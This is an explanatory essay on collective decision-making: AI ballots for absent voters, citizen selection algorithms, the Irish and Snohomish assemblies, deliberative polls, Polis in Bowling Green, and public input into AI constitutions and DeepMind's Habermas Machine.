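### Ballots cast by AI

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could vote in people's place by giving the Zurich students' ballot to GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both long superseded. They compared the models' collective rankings of the projects with the students', using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-4 scored 0.39, and 0.54 when each simulated voter had a description of one student's interests. LLaMA-2 scored close to zero without descriptions and 0.12 with them. The models' votes were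 less varied than the students', and changing the order of the projects on the ballot changed the results.

The descriptions helped, but they made GPT-4 too predictable. Students typically gave a little under half of their votes to their own district or favourite type of project, while the simulated students gave more. Some of the real students' other votes may have gone to projects that mainly benefit other people, and a model working from a list of someone's interests would tend to miss those votes.

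*Generative AI voting* (2024) examines how such errors affect the collective result. According to Pournaras's summary, the research used more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 scenarios, and replacing absent voters with inaccurate AI ballots changed the winners less under Equal Shares than under the greedy rule. Most of the models were from GPT-4's generation or earlier, so current models may make fewer or different mistakes. A stable list of winners also doesn't show that the AI ballots represented the absent voters well, since Equal Shares produces much the same list when those voters are left out.

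## Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and Snohomish County

Aarau counted people's preferences as they stood on voting day, whereas a citizens' assembly gives people time to change their minds before they vote. Organisers draw a group of residents by lot, using quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. The members hear evidence, discuss it in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. Their votes are meant to show what the whole population would think if everybody had the same chance to consider the question.

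### Choosing the members

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom 2 to 5% volunteer, and draw the members from the volunteers. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others. Quotas correct for this but give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If half of a town's residents are graduates but 80 of its 100 volunteers are, an assembly of five graduates and five others gives each graduate volunteer a 6% chance of a seat and every other volunteer a 25% chance.

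Several quotas at once make the problem harder. Suppose six people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, one of them young and the other old. Three volunteers are old graduates, and there is one volunteer of each other kind. Only four pairs meet the quotas: the young non-graduate with any of the three old graduates, or the young graduate with the old non-graduate. An algorithm that picks the first person at random and then looks for a partner who fits gives each old graduate a 22% chance of a seat. Drawing one of the four pairs at random raises this to 25%. No method can raise the lowest chance above 25%, because four graduates share one seat.

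Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, does the same for real assemblies, which have far too many possible panels to list. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates how often to draw each one so that the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer is as high as possible. Then it searches for another panel that would improve the result, adds it, and repeats until no panel helps. If solutions tie, it chooses the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on.

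They compared LEXIMIN with an older, widely used algorithm on data from ten assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was 2.6% under LEXIMIN and 0.03% or less under the older algorithm. The older algorithm rarely picked people with many overrepresented traits. Their chance of selection was typically about a hundredth of the average, too low for more frequent volunteering to make up the difference. They would have to volunteer a hundred times as often as others, which is impossible when others already volunteer 2% of the time.

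Choosing fairly among volunteers doesn't make them typical of the population. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) doubts that quotas compensate for an unrepresentative pool. An assembly can have the right number of young non-graduates and still lack those who distrust politics or can't spare the weekends.

### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Ireland's Eighth Amendment, which voters approved in 1983, gave a pregnant woman and the unborn an equal right to life, and so banned almost all abortions. In 2016 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, to consider the amendment among other topics. In her evidence to the Oireachtas (2017), Laffoy described five weekends in which members heard 25 experts, 17 advocacy and representative groups, and the stories of six women whom the amendment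 had affected. They then voted in four stages, with later ballots depending on earlier results:

| Recommendation | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Don't keep the amendment in full | 87% |
| Replace or amend it, rather than just repeal it | 56% |
| Replace it with a clause letting parliament legislate on abortion | 57% |
| Make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons | 64% |

The last figure comes from a ballot that listed 13 reasons for an abortion. For each reason, members could vote that abortion should never be lawful, or should be lawful up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks or at any stage, or they could decline to state an opinion. Laffoy's percentages leave out the members who declined. Evelyn Mahon's *Citizens Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (newDemocracy, 2017) counts them as not in favour, which reduces the 64% to just under 60%, or 52 members.

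The answers are fairly coherent. Support for allowing abortion was 91% where there was a serious risk to the woman's health, 78% where the ballot left out the word "serious", and 72% for socio-economic reasons. Mahon sees members as spread along a line from those who would never allow abortion to those who would not restrict it at all.

### What the referendum can confirm

In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to replace the amendment with a clause that lets parliament legislate on abortion. The assembly therefore looks successful as a forecast of the vote. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) describes the process as one of the most widely cited examples of deliberation shaping public decisions.

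But it is not obvious which of the assembly's votes to compare with the referendum. The 64% endorsed abortion without restriction as to reasons, which was not the question on the referendum ballot. The 57% endorsed the new clause, but only in preference to other ways of changing the amendment. The 87% rejected the old text, whatever replaced it. Anyone forecasting the referendum in 2017 could have picked any of these figures. Even a random sample of 81 people, about the number who gave an opinion on the 64% question, has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

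It is also unclear how much the five weekends changed. Twelve of 91 members (13%) voted to keep the amendment in full. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* compares this with the newspaper's poll from the month before, in which 16% of the public wanted to keep it. An ordinary poll would have given about the same result on this question.

The referendum can't test the assembly's main claim either. That claim is about what the public would think after hearing the same evidence, and most voters never heard it. And if the assembly shaped the public debate, as Carnegie UK believes, it helped cause the result it appears to have predicted.

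Other referendums had more mixed results. Ireland's earlier Constitutional Convention differed in having 33 politicians alongside its 66 citizens and in spending only one weekend on most topics, according to a comparison by the Citizens' Assembly (2023). Two of its recommendations went to a vote in May 2015. Voters approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38%, but rejected a lower minimum age for presidents by 73% to 27%.

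### Snohomish County's assembly on AI

In 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly on how the county government should use AI. The organiser, a non-profit called Civic Genius, posted 15,000 letters and selected 40 residents from those who replied. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article supported by a government-technology marketplace, 32 turned up on the first day and 29 took part in the final weekend. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* summarises the result as 40 residents approving 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, which overstates the number who voted.

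The members spent three weekends on the task and received $500 each. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that some arrived wanting the county to use no AI, while others feared the county would fall behind. The members agreed that staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, that humans should always make the final decisions, and that the county should set up an oversight board. The council had promised to receive the recommendations but had not promised to adopt them.

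A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. One saying that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79%, a single vote short if all 29 members voted. The report listed several dozen others that got more than half the vote as having "broad support".

Ireland's assembly needed only a simple majority. Under Snohomish's higher threshold, it would have rejected the existing amendment without agreeing on a replacement. A high threshold is a reasonable way to find out what nearly everyone accepts, but it favours whatever happens when no recommendation passes. In Snohomish, members with about a fifth of the vote blocked a recommendation to limit the replacement of staff.

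### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Neither assembly shows clearly how deliberation changes opinions, because the published votes were taken only at the end. Deliberative polls show this better, because organisers ask a random sample of the public the same questions before and after a weekend together discussing the issues and questioning experts. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine such polls, in which people had ranked options on thirteen issues.

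Opinions changed a lot. When one Texas electricity company asked how to meet future demand, the number of participants who put wind and solar power first fell from 103 to 65 after the discussion, and the number who put conservation first rose from 25 to 115. On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that could beat every other in a head-to-head vote changed.

The participants did not usually come closer to agreeing on the best option. List and colleagues measured this agreement essentially as the chance that two random participants have the same first choice, and that chance fell on nine of the thirteen issues. But agreement about how the options relate to each other tended to increase. Energy sources, for example, can be ordered from cheap but dirty to clean but expensive, with coal at one end, gas in the middle and wind at the other. Someone's ranking is single-peaked on this order if,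 on each side of their favourite, they rank options lower the further away they are, as in the earlier turbine example. Ranking wind first, gas second and coal third fits the order, as does the opposite ranking, but any ranking that puts gas last does not.

Duncan Black showed that majorities never cycle when everybody fits the same order. If the order is coal, gas, wind and a majority prefers coal to gas, everyone in that majority has coal as their favourite, because anyone whose favourite was gas or wind would prefer gas to coal. They therefore also prefer coal to wind, so wind can't beat coal and complete the cycle. The same argument starting from wind rules out a cycle in the other direction. A cycle among three options can occur only if, whichever option is placed in the middle, somebody ranks it last. In the earlier example of three residents, Anna and Bram both fit the order solar,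 wind, gas, but Carla puts wind last.

List and colleagues therefore measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit the same order of the options. On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points. The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. People who knew more by the end moved further towards a common order than those who knew less, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise.

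However, there was no average rise on the three issues that had already received the most public attention. Abortion in Ireland presumably belongs with these. Local government's use of AI may be more like the obscure Texan energy questions, since Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, says the main parties had not taken clear positions on it.

These results show that deliberation can make cycles less likely, but the polls had no cycles at the top to remove, because on all thirteen issues one option already beat every other before deliberation. The best-fitting order also sometimes changed afterwards, and it need not match any idea that participants had in mind. Still, an experiment in the New Haven poll suggests that the discussion itself mattered. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half second, and in each group most or all of the change came around the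 time of that discussion.

Deliberation may also make people's reasons and choices fit together better. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) studied 19 forums using an index that is high when people who agree about the considerations also agree about the options. The index rose in the vast majority of forums, and it rose most where organisers had first helped members form a group with shared norms of discussion. Without this group-building, they warn, planning for a forum to affect policy may impede its members' reasoning about complex issues. This would be a problem for assemblies like those in Ireland and Snohomish County, whose purpose is to influence policy.

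### When members are consistent but their proposals aren't

Assemblies usually vote on proposals one at a time, which creates a difficulty known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three members of an assembly on AI vote on three linked proposals:

| Member | Use AI to answer emails | If the county does this, hire someone to check the replies | Hire a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | yes |
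| Eli | yes | no | no |
| Fay | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent. Eli wants AI replies and sees no need to check them. Fay thinks AI replies would need checking but doesn't want the county to use them, so there would be nothing to check. Yet the majority views contradict each other, because most members want AI replies, most want a checker if the county uses AI replies, and most don't want a checker.

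The county hires a checker if the assembly votes on the first two proposals and lets the results decide the third, but not if it votes on the first and third and drops the second. Sequential ballots like Ireland's can prevent contradictions in this way, but whoever sets the sequence may decide the outcome.

A high threshold can prevent contradictions. If three proposals each get more than two thirds of the vote, fewer than a third of the members oppose each one. The opponents of the three proposals can't make up the whole assembly, so at least one member supports all three. If that member is consistent, the proposals are too. With 29 voters and an 80% threshold, each successful proposal has at most five opponents, so any five successful proposals share at least four supporters. Snohomish's rule therefore protects against contradictions among up to five proposals, but not among larger sets.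 But Dana, Eli and Fay's assembly would adopt nothing under such a threshold, since even the popular proposals have only two thirds of the vote.

### Influence inside and outside the room

Discussion also tends to make like-minded people more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. An assembly that starts out 60% in favour of something could end up 80% in favour without having learned much. Organisers try to prevent this with mixed groups and balanced briefings, and Fishkin (2025) argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive* that deliberation under these conditions can reduce polarisation. List and colleagues' finding that agreement on first choices fell is also evidence against a general drift to the majority's side, although averages over a whole poll could hide polarisation at individual tables.

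Some members may dominate the others. Tufts University's *Deliberative democracy* lists the objection that marginalised people speak more freely among themselves than in a room with powerful people. Quotas don't solve this, because a group that makes up 10% of the county gets four of 40 seats, and when members sit at five tables of eight, each of the four may be the only one at their table. Civic Genius had members talk in pairs before speaking to larger groups, which probably helps. Some researchers have tried using an AI system as the mediator. Anonymous voting protects people who disagree with the loudest speaker, but in Snohomish members could watch the count change while they voted, so late voters knew which side was winning.

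The organisers have more influence than any member because they choose the speakers and the questions. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reports that the Pro Life Campaign called the Irish assembly a farce that lacked balance. Laffoy responded that she had chosen impartial experts on the facts, invited both sides to present the ethical arguments, and balanced the advocacy groups. This was a serious effort at fairness, but it relied on her judgement of who was impartial. The Irish Times also describes heated exchanges after the assembly voted to reform the amendment rather than repeal it, and some members said they had followed the chair's advice.

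Members can sometimes push back. The Irish members got the list of reasons on the final ballot extended from eight to 13, and one of their additions, socio-economic reasons, won a large majority. In Snohomish, a member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of the environmental damage from data centres. Youngblood replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators agreed to add as an appendix. This kept the dissent on record, but the assembly had not approved the recommendations.

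Even a well-run assembly may end up with views very different from those of the public it represents, because only its members have changed their minds. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a deliberative poll asked people to rank three kinds of head of state. The number whose first choice was the referendum proposal, a president appointed by parliament, rose from 69 to 209 out of about 330. Australians then voted the proposal down. One response is that assemblies only advise. Laffoy told the parliamentary committee that the assembly should not usurp the role of elected politicians, and Irish voters had the final say. Snohomish's residents get no such vote, so any difference between the assembly's views and the public's matters more there if the council treats the recommendations as public opinion.

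### Do assemblies reveal values or form them?

People can change their votes without changing how they rank their values, because evidence can correct their judgement of which options serve those values. The Texans who switched from wind and solar power to conservation may have wanted clean and affordable energy all along, and learned that using less energy served that aim better. Participants' average score on factual questions in the deliberative polls rose by 22 percentage points, so they did learn a lot. If learning explains all of the change, the second set of answers is better evidence of the same values.

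But three of the Texas polls also asked people to rank broad goals, which are closer to values, and the top goal changed in all three. In one, it changed from using renewable resources to maintaining environmental quality. This change seems to reveal a value, since people moved from a means to the end it serves. In another, the top goal changed from meeting everyone's basic electricity needs to ensuring an adequate supply. That might reflect a new belief about what threatens people's access to electricity or a real change in priorities, and we can't tell which from the rankings.

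Some participants seem to have started without a settled preference. In the poll with the large shift towards conservation, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single first choice among the policies before the discussion, compared with 224 afterwards. In Snohomish, a software engineer named Dhruv Raithatha told KNKX that he had come to consider social and fairness issues he hadn't originally thought about. He may have already cared about fairness without connecting it to AI, or he may have started to care about it that weekend.

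If deliberation forms values, an assembly's vote is an estimate of what people would come to value after hearing particular speakers and arguments, not a measure of what the population values now. That may still be a good basis for policy, but it makes the choice of speakers much more important. Several assemblies with different organisers could consider the same question. If they reached similar conclusions, the conclusions would be less likely to depend on the organisers' choices. Youngblood says that separate groups in Snohomish came up with similar ideas, but they had all heard the same experts.

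## Online voting on statements in Bowling Green and in Anthropic's public constitution

A citizens' assembly can discuss a question for several weekends, but it has only a few dozen members and the organisers choose the question. Polis, an open-source website, has no discussion, but thousands of people can take part, and they write the questions themselves by posting short statements for each other to vote on. Polis became known through Taiwan, which used it to consult the public on regulating Uber. In 2023 Anthropic used it to collect rules for a chatbot, and in 2025 a county in Kentucky used it to plan for the next 25 years.

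### How Polis finds groups and agreement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the procedure:

1. The organiser posts a question and some example statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of their own, which moderators may reject.
2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty, because few people see every statement, so it fills each gap with the average of the votes that the statement did get.
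3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the two combinations of statements that separate participants the most. People who voted alike end up close together. The software leaves out almost everyone with fewer than seven votes, because they would bunch up in the middle.
4. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and most distinct from each other.

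Polis can then rank the statements by group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware":

$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}$$

Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $N_g(s)$ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. Each fraction estimates the share of the group that would agree. The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when a statement has few votes.

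Suppose 98 people in group A and 48 in group B vote on two statements:

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Agreement overall | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the main road | 94 agree (0.95) | 14 agree (0.30) | 74% | 0.285 |
| Plant more trees | 69 agree (0.70) | 34 agree (0.70) | 71% | 0.49 |

The road has more supporters, but the trees rank higher because low support in even one group lowers the product. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) classes this method as bridging-based ranking, a family of rules that favour whatever appeals to people who usually disagree.

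*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a stricter rule from the same family. The rule scores a statement by the share of people who agree with it in the group that likes it least, which is egalitarian aggregation applied to groups instead of people. The two rules can pick different winners. If 60% of group B supported the road instead of 30%, the product rule would rank the road above the trees (0.57 to 0.49), but the stricter rule would still rank the trees first (0.70 to 0.60).

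The scores also depend on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. The software always finds at least two groups, so it can't show that a population is undivided. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the groups in 112 of them from the final votes. The number of groups changed in 42. The software starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't think the recalculated groups are more correct, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a group on a Polis map exists as a faction outside it.

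### Eight thousand people in Warren County

Warren County, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 143,000 people and expects to have 233,000 by 2050. About 100 community leaders had already worked on a long-term plan. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, the county then opened a Polis conversation from 14 February to 17 March 2025, asking what people wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped run the project, reports in *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* that nearly 8,000 residents shared 3,940 ideas and voted on them over a million times.

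Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could join, so the participants selected themselves. Apolitical puts them at about one in ten Bowling Green residents, but that compares people from the whole county with the population of one city. They were at most 6% of the county's population. Polis normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so some who used two devices may have been counted twice.

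When voting closed, Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and summarised how much agreement each attracted. This took minutes, and the project team estimated that it saved 28 days of work. More than half the ideas had the agreement of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. The most popular ideas included bringing specialist doctors to the area, so that patients wouldn't have to drive to Nashville, and protecting historic buildings.

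In 2026 a follow-up analysis of community preferences matched the ideas to the headings of the county's next comprehensive plan, such as housing and transport. For each cluster of similar ideas, the analysts looked at how evenly support was spread across groups of participants, and classed the cluster as broadly supported, broadly opposed or polarising. Residents broadly supported better-paid jobs, more sidewalks, protecting farmland, and building sewers and drains before new houses. They broadly opposed more billboards along the interstate, and they didn't much like the idea of branding Bowling Green an "AI capital". They were divided on fluoride and nuclear energy.

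A committee that includes some of the original community leaders is now reviewing these findings before the planners set goals. That gives the leaders a good deal of influence, because someone still has to choose what to do first from a list of things that nearly everyone likes.

So far, residents can see few results. The only action Apolitical reports is the county's request for federal money to redevelop the riverfront, which had emerged as a clear priority. In surveys after the online voting, 83% of participants expected it to improve the plan, and 96% of local leaders said the report helped them represent residents. These figures are encouraging, but they measure expectations of an unfinished plan.

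### Why most statements win

Polis conversations usually produce a lot of agreement, so 80% agreement on half of all ideas is less remarkable than it sounds. In Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

One reason is that residents could agree with as many statements as they liked. In Aarau, a point for one project left one less for the others, whereas a Bowling Green resident could vote for bike lanes, wider roads and lower taxes all at once. The 2026 analysis found that residents liked bike lanes and trails, but support became mixed if these needed large tax increases or took space from cars. Residents also agreed on the need for affordable housing but were divided over rent regulation, mandates and taxes as ways to get it. A ranking by consensus will therefore tend to put vague goals above the means of reaching them, although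 the county has to decide on the means.

Participants may also write statements that they expect others to like. People disagreed with the organisers' opening statements in 29% of their votes, but with other participants' statements in 17%.

The software adds to this, because it doesn't pick the next statement purely at random. It gives each one a weight in the draw:

$$\text{weight} = \left[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,(1+8 \cdot 2^{-S/5})\right]^2$$

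where $a$ and $p$ are the estimated shares of people who agree and pass, $E$ measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and $S$ is its number of votes so far. The last factor gives new statements a chance, starting at 9 and falling towards 1. But $a$ rewards agreement and nothing rewards disagreement. After 30 votes, the estimated share is 31/32 for a statement that everybody agreed with and 1/32 for one that everybody opposed. If they are otherwise equal, the popular statement has $31^2$, or 961, times the weight of the unpopular one. Participants therefore meet popular statements far more often than the full list would suggest.

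A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so the order of statements may have changed while Bowling Green was still voting. Gelauff points out that the bug also created a natural experiment. If conversations from those months contain just as much agreement as others, the weighting isn't the cause.

### The votes nobody cast

Nearly 8,000 people in Bowling Green cast over a million votes, an average of at least 125 each, but that covers only about 3% of the ideas. Gelauff found that participants could keep adding statements in some conversations. In those conversations, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements.

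Filling the gaps with averages is harmless if the people who voted on a statement resemble those who didn't. But suppose a church shares the link on the last weekend, and its members post ideas that hardly any earlier participants come back to see. The software would fill in everyone else's missing votes on those ideas with an average drawn almost entirely from the churchgoers. The consensus score avoids this mistake by counting only real votes, but it can rest on very few of them. If two groups each cast five votes on a statement, all in favour, its score is $(6/7)^2$, or 0.73, which is higher than most statements get from hundreds of voters.

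Other people cast too few votes to be included in the calculation. A quarter of the participants in Gelauff's collection cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten came back for another. Most of that quarter would miss the seven-vote minimum, so they have no place on the map and no effect on the groups. They probably have the least time for or interest in local politics, and organisers already find such people hardest to reach.

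### A public constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle. In RLHF, people make that choice. In 2023 the principles came from a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, wanted to know what the public would write instead.

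In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A survey company recruited them to match the population in age, gender, income and region, so self-selection was less of a problem than in Bowling Green. But participants also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in the past few months. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. However, far fewer people discuss a product with their family than have heard of it, and those who do may well want different things from it.

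Turning the statements into a constitution took several steps:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. This left 275. One that went was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way of doing so.
2. The researchers ran Polis's grouping method, which gave two groups, and scored each statement for group-informed consensus. The median score was 0.70.
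3. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. The last one in scored 0.723.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

According to Anthropic (2023), the resulting constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appeared in the company's own constitution. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

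The researchers list choices they could have made differently at each step. Moderation removed three quarters of what people wrote. The cut-off depended on the length of the constitution Anthropic's employees had written, and a longer one would have lowered it. It doesn't reflect a view about how much agreement a rule needs before it can govern a chatbot. Merging similar statements stopped an idea from counting several times because several people had posted it. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, says that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team wasn't sure it had made the right choice. Every principle also got equal weight, though people surely care about some more than others.

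### What the cut-off removed

Two of the rejected statements were close to opposites: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution contains no principle about that conflict. The model still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination, and its answer will depend on other parts of its training, which the public had no say in.

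*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair. With two groups, a product of 0.723 requires agreement from at least 72% of each, so the smaller group, which had about a third of the participants, could block any principle. But this protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of the participants, spread evenly across both groups, opposed a principle that everyone else supported, it would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and go into the constitution. People with disabilities could easily be in that position, since they may not vote alike on enough other statements to form a group.

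Huang and colleagues conclude from the high scores that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. They may be right, but the scores would look much the same if people had mostly voted on statements too vague to oppose. The researchers partly accept this, noting that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. It would help to report the disagreements as well, as Bowling Green's analysts did with their polarising category. Some evidence suggests that the choice of summary matters to participants. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary chosen with a method from voting theory than by the one from Polis.

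### Did the public constitution change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, both now long superseded, that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which means they would choose it in about 53% of comparisons.

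The clearest difference was in bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, the public model relied less on stereotypes for all nine characteristics tested. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

The public model was also more willing to answer factual questions that some people dispute. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, its answers resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points in every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the gap isn't a failure, because the public asked for an impartial chatbot, and a test that scores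 models on how closely they match people's opinions will give an impartial one a lower score.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its 75 principles. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts. For example, a model can't learn much from a principle about accessibility if no prompt involves someone with accessibility needs.

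### When one person's votes don't fit together

Polis doesn't check whether a participant's votes are consistent. Suppose somebody agrees with both of the rejected statements, the one for the common good and the one for individual liberty. Suppose also that the two are equally popular and separate the groups equally sharply, in opposite directions. One vote moves her to the left of the map and the other moves her just as far to the right, so she ends up in the middle. She is then at the same point as somebody who was undecided and passed on both statements, or somebody who never saw either.

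The moderators of the chatbot conversation removed duplicate statements, which eliminated the easiest way to measure how stable people's responses were. Someone who votes on two near-duplicates answers almost the same question twice, much as participants in the kidney studies did by design.

Some contradictions arise because the software records authors as agreeing with their own statements, although people sometimes post a view just to see how others react. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict whether they agreed with the statements they had written, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the 6,980 statements where this was possible. These predictions are rough, so the real share could be quite different.

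A high cut-off protects small sets of principles against contradictions, as Snohomish County's threshold did. But at 72% agreement, four principles that can't all be true could all pass even if every voter were consistent. The public constitution has 75 principles, and Huang and colleagues left the model to handle conflicts between them.

### What AI companies have asked since

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people about particular responses instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read at least five prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic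 content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

Vagueness is less likely to help a response win when people can compare it with three others. But participants never read the Model Spec, so the 80% figure doesn't show that they approve of it. The reasoning model had previously trained on human preference data, so its choices may have matched theirs for reasons unrelated to the document. Participants also compared responses without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI gives the example of someone judging erotica without considering children's safety.

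OpenAI's researchers, and separately an AI system, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. This project, too, concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and it left their disagreements with each other for later research. OpenAI has since said, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

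In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* credits contributors inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described dialogues with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes that these dialogues might inform the constitution. It has also heard from nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI (Anthropic, *Societal Impacts*).

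These exercises reach people whom a vote on short statements would miss, and in a long conversation a theologian can explain a conflict between two values that a Polis participant could only vote on. But Anthropic chose which traditions to invite, and the users described their experiences rather than voting on rules. Lawfare notes that it is still unclear whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

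## The Habermas Machine and AI-written group statements

Polis can only find agreement on statements that participants have already written. If half a town likes one statement and half likes another, the software can't draft a compromise. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that uses a language model to draft compromises for small groups. They built it at Google DeepMind and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They credit him with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

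### How the machine writes a statement

About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to each other:

1. Each person privately writes down an opinion and the reasons for it, in 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
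4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant privately criticises the chosen statement. The machine drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants vote again.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Step 3 is a small virtual democracy that uses predictions in place of votes. The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, using the Bradley-Terry model.

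The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats all the others wins, and if three statements form a cycle, the method in effect overrides the weakest of the three majorities. Tessler and colleagues chose it because near-identical statements don't split the vote. Suppose three of five people want a lower voting age, and the model drafts three almost identical statements in favour and one against. If people voted only for their favourite, each statement in favour might get one vote, and the statement against would win with two. Under the Schulze method, each statement in favour beats it by three votes to two. The Borda rule has the opposite problem to vote splitting, because a slightly worse copy of a statement gives the original extra points, as gas did for wind in the earlier energy example.

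### The comparison with human mediators

In one experiment, 439 people took part in 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators had training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's in 56% of judgements.

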